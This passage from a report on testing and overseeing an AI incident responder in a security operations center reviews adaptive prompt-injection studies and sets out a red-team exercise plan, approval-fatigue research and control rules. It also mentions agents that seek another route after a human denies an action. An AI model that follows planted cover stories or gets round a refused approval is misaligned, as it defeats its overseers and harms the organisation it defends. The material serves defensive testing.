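The analysts should reach their own verdicts before they see the responder's. Otherwise a convincing report may sway them, and their agreement will look like evidence that the report was right. If the endpoint software also blocks things on its own, the SOC has to record which tool took each action, or it may credit the responder with stopping an attack that another product stopped.

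A few months of shadow mode may include no serious intrusion, so the SOC should add harmless imitations of known attacks. Shadow mode also can't show the effects of an action that nobody carried out. An exercise can fill part of this gap. Blakely, Billings and colleagues studied whether a prototype agent helped human operators at a 2022 NATO exercise in Estonia (*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*). Each of the six teams had a simulated power grid to monitor and orders to obstruct the others.

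### Defences that passed fixed tests

None of these tests shows whether a responder can withstand an informed attacker. Developers usually measure resistance to prompt injection with a fixed list of known attack texts, but an adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and revises the attack text until it works.

Defences that stop nearly all fixed attacks can still fail against adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, Spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it and not obey instructions in it. Fixed attacks beat it as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Another, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on examples of attacks. Fixed attacks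 succeeded against it 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks 96%.

Tests in 2026 gave similar results. *AutoDojo* (2026) examined ten defences and found that fixed tests often made them look much stronger than they were. On one model, the filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had beaten the same filter 71% of the time, but the models and tasks differed between the two studies, and *AutoDojo* deliberately used a low-effort attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50.0% against defences that had done well on fixed tests.

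Fixed tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate good models from better ones. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the leading models have been close to the best possible score on them since late 2025. A vendor's near-perfect result on such a test is now weak evidence of how good its product is.

*AutoDojo* found that designs still gave protection if they restricted the whole system instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while an ordinary software filter that checked each answer before release leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This supports the case for action gates, although software has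 no way to recognise a wrong diagnosis that is as simple as searching an answer for a known secret.

These studies mostly involve chatbots and office assistants, and in some of them the attacker got more feedback than an intruder would get from a security operations center. In Canale's test on security alerts, though, the attacker learned only whether the responder had closed the case, and still hid more than half of the remaining attacks from the weaker model.

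### A red-team exercise step by step

Suppose the company in the React2Shell example wants to red-team its responder. It first copies the relevant part of its network, including the SIEM and the action gate, and records the version number of the whole responder.

The company then decides what access the attackers have. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model itself from those who see its numerical scores and those who see only its final output. For a responder, the attackers' starting position also matters: one team might only be able to send requests to the public website, while another controls a single office computer. Both teams should know the prompts and the gate's rules, even though a real intruder may not. Well-informed testers find weaknesses faster, and a defence that works only while its design is secret will fail after a leak.

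Each goal should be an event that the company can observe, such as the responder closing the case while the attacker still controls the web server, isolating the payment server, or using up its action budget before the real attack begins. A goal such as "confuse the model" is too vague to score.

Before testing the defences, the team should show that its attack works with them switched off. Otherwise the attack may fail only because it is weak. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an automated adaptive attack, but in most set-ups the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper therefore does not count the failed attack as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. The team should also run the same intrusion without any planted text, to find out how often the responder makes the mistake unprompted.

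In the main part of the exercise, the attackers write several texts, try them, keep those that came closest to the goal, revise them and try again. For example, if a text fails because the responder checks the ticketing system, the attackers should next try to create a ticket. A program can repeat this process thousands of times, but people can find attacks that it misses. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded on every case in a selected set, compared with 69% for an automated search.

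The team should use ordinary software to determine whether an attack succeeded, for example by looking at whether the firewall isolated the server. A language model is convenient for judging results, but Nasr and colleagues warn that text that deceives the defender can also deceive the judge, and they checked their own successes by hand. The team should separately record lesser harm, such as a summary that leaves out the intrusion, because someone might later rely on that summary.

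Testers should try each attack repeatedly, because a model may resist a text once and follow it the next time. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, so a success rate is almost meaningless without the number of attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate for a hundred attempts would have been about 99%. Some cases were evidently much harder to break than others, so testers should report results for each case as well as the average.

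After a repair, the team first repeats the attacks that worked before. It then needs to try new adaptive attacks, because blocking one wording may leave many similar ones that still work. Ideally, some of the attackers did not see how the repair was developed and so do not share its designers' assumptions. The company should also rerun its ordinary incidents and harmless cases, since a responder can become harder to fool just by never closing a case.

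### What a clean result proves

Suppose a responder fails each trial with probability p. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 300 | 1% |
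| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Nguyen's provenance check stopped all eight attacks in his test, and Agent-Lock stopped all 15 injections and forged logs in Addington's. These results are encouraging, but on their own they can't rule out failure rates of 31% for the provenance check and 18% for Agent-Lock. A responder that failed 31% of the time would still pass eight trials in a row about once in 20 attempts.

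Addington ran each of his 15 cases five times. Counting these runs as 75 independent trials would lower the limit to about 4%, but a responder that handles a log entry correctly once will probably do so again, so the extra runs are little evidence of how it will handle other entries. For the same reason, a hundred alerts from one maintenance script are closer to one trial than to a hundred.

The calculation suits accidental errors best. Harmless alerts are plentiful, so a large SOC could collect 30,000 varied ones in shadow mode. If the responder proposed containment for none of them, the SOC could reasonably conclude that its false-containment rate is below about one in 10,000, provided future activity resembles the test activity. Establishing a similar limit for missed intrusions would require 30,000 different intrusions, which no SOC has.

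The calculation fails against an adaptive attacker because the attacker chooses the trials. Suppose 1% of plausible cover stories would fool a responder. An attacker who tries 300 of them at random on a private copy of the same product has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker then uses only that one, and the failure rate in real attacks may be close to 100%. The attacker also learns from each attempt, so the trials are not independent either.

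Nasr and colleagues write that the most a red-team test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A report of a clean result is therefore most useful when it states how many people attacked, for how long, with what access and how many attempts, and which goals they failed to reach. A customer can then judge whether a real attacker would try harder. If four experts who knew the whole design spent two weeks trying to get the responder to isolate the payment server and failed, that is much stronger evidence than a perfect score on 300 old attack texts. The evidence is stronger still if the gate has a rule that forbids isolating that server, because the testers can then concentrate on looking for a way around the rule.

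## Human approval and trust when time is short

Thorough testing takes weeks, and some decisions about a responder can't wait that long. An intrusion may spread before anyone can review the action the responder proposes. An urgent update may have to go out before staff can run the usual tests. In both cases, somebody has to decide with incomplete evidence how far to trust the responder.

### Three positions on human review

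The AI Now Institute takes the strictest position, advising organisations not to use AI agents in cyber defence at all. It adds, "Human oversight is not enough." Its advice covers any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code, reach security-critical systems or inform security decisions, which includes almost every automated responder.

The AI Now Institute argues that language models cannot separate data from instructions, and that no change to the model will fix this. An organisation could restrict the agent, but this also removes much of its usefulness. It could require a person to approve each action, but that person would have to be present all the time, which defeats the purpose of automation. The institute also expects that the person will approve bad actions because of fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it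 is wrong.

The institute's experiment supports only part of this argument. Its researchers attacked coding agents that were reviewing software, not responders. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the agents were running in modes that let them approve their own commands, so the experiment did not test human review. The case against human review therefore rests on earlier research. The objection to restrictions is also weaker for a responder than for a coding agent, because a coding agent needs to run many kinds of command, while a responder that can only request a few fixed actions can still do most of its job.

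The Australian Signals Directorate says organisations should increase an agent's autonomy gradually, with people approving high-impact actions and able to interrupt the agent. But it does not explain what to do when a high-impact action can't wait for approval.

Addington argues that if a person must review every decision, the agent merely makes recommendations. To conserve analysts' attention, his Agent-Lock gate avoids interrupting them about low-risk actions based on trusted evidence, but it never relaxes a hard safety rule to save an interruption. His published tests do not measure how many interruptions this saves.

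### How often reviewers catch mistakes

In the most relevant experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 reported emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw verdicts and short justifications from Microsoft's phishing agent, along with the agent's approximate accuracy. Bono altered some verdicts so that each analyst in this group saw one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious.

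When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those working without the agent. When it wrongly flagged a legitimate email, its verdict had no clear effect. 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict judged the email malicious, but so did 48% of those working without the agent. Human review was therefore a weak check on both kinds of mistake. Each percentage is based on only about 50 judgments, so the exact figures are uncertain.

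Analysts still found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when they skipped the emails the agent had cleared and its verdicts were all correct. Microsoft, which sells the agent, concludes that people don't need to recheck cleared emails because they mostly agree with the agent. A SOC could instead have an analyst judge a sample of cleared cases without seeing the agent's verdict.

A larger experiment measured approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who did coding work with an AI agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker,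 auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

These testers were not security analysts, and nothing of their own was at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which responders often make.

Anthropic's announcement is the closest thing to a vendor's answer to AI Now, although it is not a direct reply. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. One was Sonnet 5, which AI Now's researchers had compromised in auto mode in slightly older versions of the software. The attempts used 72 fixed scenarios that the testers had developed against an earlier model, so they don't show that auto mode would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

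People find it even harder to notice when an attacker controls the agent they are working with. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with a manipulated agent on tasks such as choosing a job applicant. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and technical experts sometimes did worse than others. Warnings helped most when they interrupted the work and were quick to verify.

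Results were more encouraging in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), where people working with a language model missed fewer intrusions, although the test had only 24 participants. People can also trust AI too little. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with security recommendations they believed came from AI.

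The best evidence on time pressure comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice led pathologists to abandon a correct judgment in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but that their errors were larger under pressure.

Early experience with a tool also affects how much people trust it. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people sorting alerts in a simulated security operations centre. Those who first saw correct recommendations often began accepting them almost automatically, while those who saw early mistakes kept overriding the tool even after it improved. The paper does not give the number of participants, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

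Many organisations seem to rely on human review anyway. In SimSpace's survey of 93 senior leaders, *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), 73% said their SOCs make moderate or heavy use of AI agents. Only 29% run attack simulations continuously, while 44% run them no more than twice a year, if at all. The question covered exercises in general, so the survey does not show how many organisations test the agents themselves. SimSpace also sells such testing. Salivio (2026), in *AI cyber confidence outpaces testing readiness, study finds*, quotes SimSpace's technology chief as saying that companies don't test agents rigorously before deployment and seem to count on people to catch the agents' errors. Bono's and Anthropic's results suggest that people will miss many of these errors.

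### Authority granted in advance

People can avoid some rushed approvals by making the decision before an attack. An organisation can let the responder take actions that are reversible, affect few machines and end after a set time, and require it to ask a person about anything else. For example:

*If the endpoint software reports password theft on an office laptop, the responder may isolate that laptop for up to an hour. It may not isolate more than five laptops at once.*

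The action gate enforces the limits, so they hold even if an attacker deceives the model. The security team can also discuss the rule calmly, test it and work out how much harm a mistake would do.

Rules written in advance help only if they settle the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three arrangements on 113 people with no professional software background, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group was asked to approve each action, a second had an automatic reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance using "allow", "ask" or "never".

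The group with advance rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that reviewed every action, mainly because 114 of the first group's 140 rules were set to "ask". People in that group were asked about and approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Security staff might write better rules, but a SOC should check how many of its own rules only postpone the decision.

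Human approval is useful only if analysts can give the remaining requests enough attention. In Canale's simulation, making the network ten times larger halved the share of attacks the system could find within a fixed limit on false alarms. Attackers could also deliberately use up analysts' attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind warning about attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

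Approvals also work better when checking is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when correcting them took extra effort. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant for a working SOC that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the final decision. To make checking easy, an approval request should link to the original log entries and state what the action would interrupt and how to reverse it.

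*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and tracking how their acceptance rates change as they tire. A SOC can also occasionally insert a wrong proposal, with the action disabled, and count how many reviewers reject it. It would then have data on its own staff and would not need to rely on studies of programmers or office workers.

If an analyst refuses a request to isolate a server, the approval gate should hold all disruptive actions against that server until the analyst has reviewed the case again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a person denies a request. The responder might, for example, disable every account that uses the server, which would have much the same effect as isolating it.

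### A ransomware attack under three arrangements

Suppose a ransomware attack begins at night. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The attacker takes over an office laptop at minute 0 and steals an administrator's password from it at minute 4.
- If nobody intervenes, the attacker signs in to a file server at minute 15, deletes the backups at minute 25, and starts encrypting the company's 200 servers at minute 35, at a rate of four a minute.
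- The responder takes two minutes to detect an event, investigate it and propose an action.
- The on-call analyst opens the first request after 20 minutes and needs five minutes to check each proposal.
- Isolating the laptop before minute 15 ends the attack. After that, someone must isolate the file server.
- With full autonomy, the responder also isolates a healthy server, a mistake like those that models often made in Barnes's tests.

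| Minute | Full approval | Advance authority | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Responder asks to isolate the laptop | Responder isolates the laptop and alerts the analyst | Responder isolates the laptop and the healthy file server |
| 15 | Attacker signs in to the file server | Attack is over | Attack is over, but staff can't use the file server |
| 17 | Responder asks to isolate the file server | | |
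| 25 | Attacker deletes the backups | | |
| 26 | Analyst opens the first request | Analyst starts checking the case | Analyst starts checking the case |
| 31 | Analyst approves isolating the laptop, too late | Analyst confirms the theft and resets the password | Analyst reconnects the file server |
| 35 | Encryption begins | | |
| 36 | Analyst approves isolating the file server | | |
| Result | Four servers encrypted and the backups lost | One laptop offline | One laptop offline and a 25-minute server outage |

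Full approval would have worked if the analyst had opened and approved the first request within nine minutes. If the analyst had taken an hour to open it, the attacker would have encrypted 164 servers. That delay is realistic, since 42% of the leaders in SimSpace's survey reported an average response time of one to six hours.

Advance authority helps less if the attack begins somewhere the rules do not cover. Suppose the laptop has no endpoint software, so the first sign of the attack is the sign-in to the file server. The responder can propose isolating the server at minute 17, but the analyst does not approve until minute 42, when the attacker has already encrypted 28 servers. With full autonomy, the responder could have isolated the file server at minute 17 and saved all 28.

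The company can narrow this gap without giving the responder full autonomy. For example, it could let the responder block the deletion of backups for two hours, which would rarely disrupt work. The attacker would still encrypt 28 servers, but the company could restore them. It could also let the responder isolate file servers at night, when an outage does less harm and the threshold for containment is lower.

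As with an emergency rule, an isolation that expires too early may let the attacker back in. The time limit should therefore be longer than the slowest plausible human response, and the gate should alert a second person before the isolation expires. If nobody answers, an office laptop can stay isolated, but the company may prefer to reconnect a payment server. The company should decide this in advance for each type of machine.

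None of the three arrangements would stop an attacker who moves from the laptop to another machine within seconds, as in the fastest intrusions, because the responder needs two minutes. Simpler automatic blocking in the endpoint software might stop such an attacker.

### Four hours to test an update

The second deadline arises when an update is urgent. Suppose attackers have found a cover story that makes the responder close cases of real intrusions. The vendor releases a corrected model and prompt at noon, and the company wants to install them by 5 p.m. Each trial takes five minutes, so the company can run 1,920 trials in four hours on its 40 copies of the test environment. Staff then have an hour to study the results.

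| Time | Trials | What staff test |
|---|---|---|
| Noon to 1 p.m. | 480 | The changed part, using many versions of the cover story and genuine maintenance that resembles it |
| 1 to 3 p.m. | 960 | Eight of the most damaging failures, such as isolating the payment server or closing a ransomware case, with 120 trials each |
| 3 to 4 p.m. | 480 | Breadth, using 100 old attacks that the previous version resisted and 380 ordinary harmless alerts |

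Staff test the changed part first because there is little reason to install a correction that doesn't work. They include genuine maintenance cases to check that the new version hasn't simply started treating every explanation as an attack. They test for the most damaging failures next, so that they learn about them even if testing runs late or has to stop early. Broad testing comes last because it is mostly for finding smaller problems that staff can correct after release.

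The old attacks belong in the plan because a correction can weaken a defence that used to work. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, retested the automatic checker after Anthropic strengthened it. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If an update has the same effect on the company's responder, retesting it on 100 randomly chosen attacks that it previously withstood has about an 87% chance of revealing at least one new failure.

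By the earlier calculation for tests without a failure, 120 clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 2.5%, and the 380 harmless alerts, even with no wrong isolations, cannot rule out a false-containment rate of 0.8%. If the company gets 1,000 similar alerts a day, that rate would mean eight wrong isolations daily.

Extra test environments also can't make up for a short test when the attacker learns from each attempt. With 40 copies of the environment, the team can pursue five separate lines of attack for each damaging failure. But the attacker has to see each result before revising the text for the next attempt, so each line gets only 24 attempts in two hours, while a real attacker might keep trying for weeks.

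The company can compensate by temporarily restricting whatever it couldn't test.

| What four hours cannot test | Temporary restriction |
|---|---|
| Rare legitimate work, such as month-end accounting | A person must approve any isolation of a finance server |
| An attacker who adapts for days | A person must approve closing any high-risk case |
| The effect of saved notes on later cases | The responder saves no new notes |
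| Many false alarms at once | The responder may isolate no more than five laptops at a time |

Restricting the new version's actions does not help if it misses an attack. To guard against this, the company can run the old and new versions side by side and close a case only when both classify it as harmless. The old version has a known weakness, but an attacker would then need a false explanation that gets past both. Analysts will have more cases to read, so the company should do this only until it finishes its usual tests.

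### Writing down the argument

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It requires the company to state what it is relying on. A claim such as "Version 12 may isolate office laptops without approval for the next 72 hours" is better than "The responder passed its tests", which is too vague. The company then divides the claim into smaller ones and records the evidence for each, what remains unknown, and what would make it withdraw the permission.

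| Claim | Evidence | What remains unknown | Reason to withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responder can isolate only office laptops | The gate forbids other targets, and 120 attempts to isolate the payment server failed | Whether the gate has an undiscovered flaw | Any successful action against another type of machine |
| It rarely isolates a healthy laptop | No wrong isolation in 380 harmless alerts | Whether the true rate is as high as 0.8% | More than two wrong isolations in a day |
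| Staff can quickly reverse a mistake | Staff reconnected a test laptop in four minutes | Whether this works during a wider outage | Any isolation that takes more than 15 minutes to reverse |
| A person will review each isolation within 30 minutes | The on-call analyst answered a test alert at night | Whether two incidents might overlap | Any alert that goes unanswered for 30 minutes |

*SENTINEL-RL* lists what security chiefs ask about before they authorise an autonomous agent: the consequences of false alarms, whether its actions can be reversed, safe testing, audit records, and when a person must step in. An assurance case should address each of these. It should also record any staff objections, because the person who approves the update may have little time to ask who disagreed.

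The case needs to expire after 72 hours. The company should then either replace the emergency evidence with results from its usual tests or remove the permission.

### Withdrawing trust and restoring it

The responder should lose its authority at once if there are signs that someone has compromised it, if its version changes without approval, or if it takes an action that the gate should have blocked. For weaker signs, such as a rise in the number of actions that staff reverse, the company can first require approval for each action and then investigate.

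Anthropic's coding tool has a simple version of this mechanism. It returns to manual approval after its checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. A SOC could use a similar rule when its gate keeps rejecting a responder's proposals.

If the AI responder loses its authority to act without approval after three forbidden proposals, an attacker could plant text that provokes them and force the SOC back to manual approval just before the real attack. When this happens, the system should alert a person immediately and keep a few fixed playbooks running, such as one that isolates a laptop when the endpoint software detects ransomware. Several blocked proposals that trace back to the same outside text are also evidence of an attack.

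Restoring the system's authority should depend on new tests of whatever went wrong. A long run of approvals is weak evidence because people may approve out of habit or fatigue, as *Let the Agent Do It?* warns. Staff can also trust the system too little. The people Malamas and Koutras observed often stayed suspicious after early mistakes, even when the tool had become more accurate.

Staff also need to practise working without the responder, since they may have to take over in the middle of an attack. In SimSpace's exercises, performance initially fell by 10% to 20% when teams adopted a new tool or AI agent. Teams that took part in frequent, full-scale exercises then gained about three to five points per exercise on a 100-point scale. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the exercises, and SimSpace has an interest in recommending more of them. But a team that has never worked without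 its responder will probably also do badly at first, and it is safer for that to happen in an exercise than during an attack.
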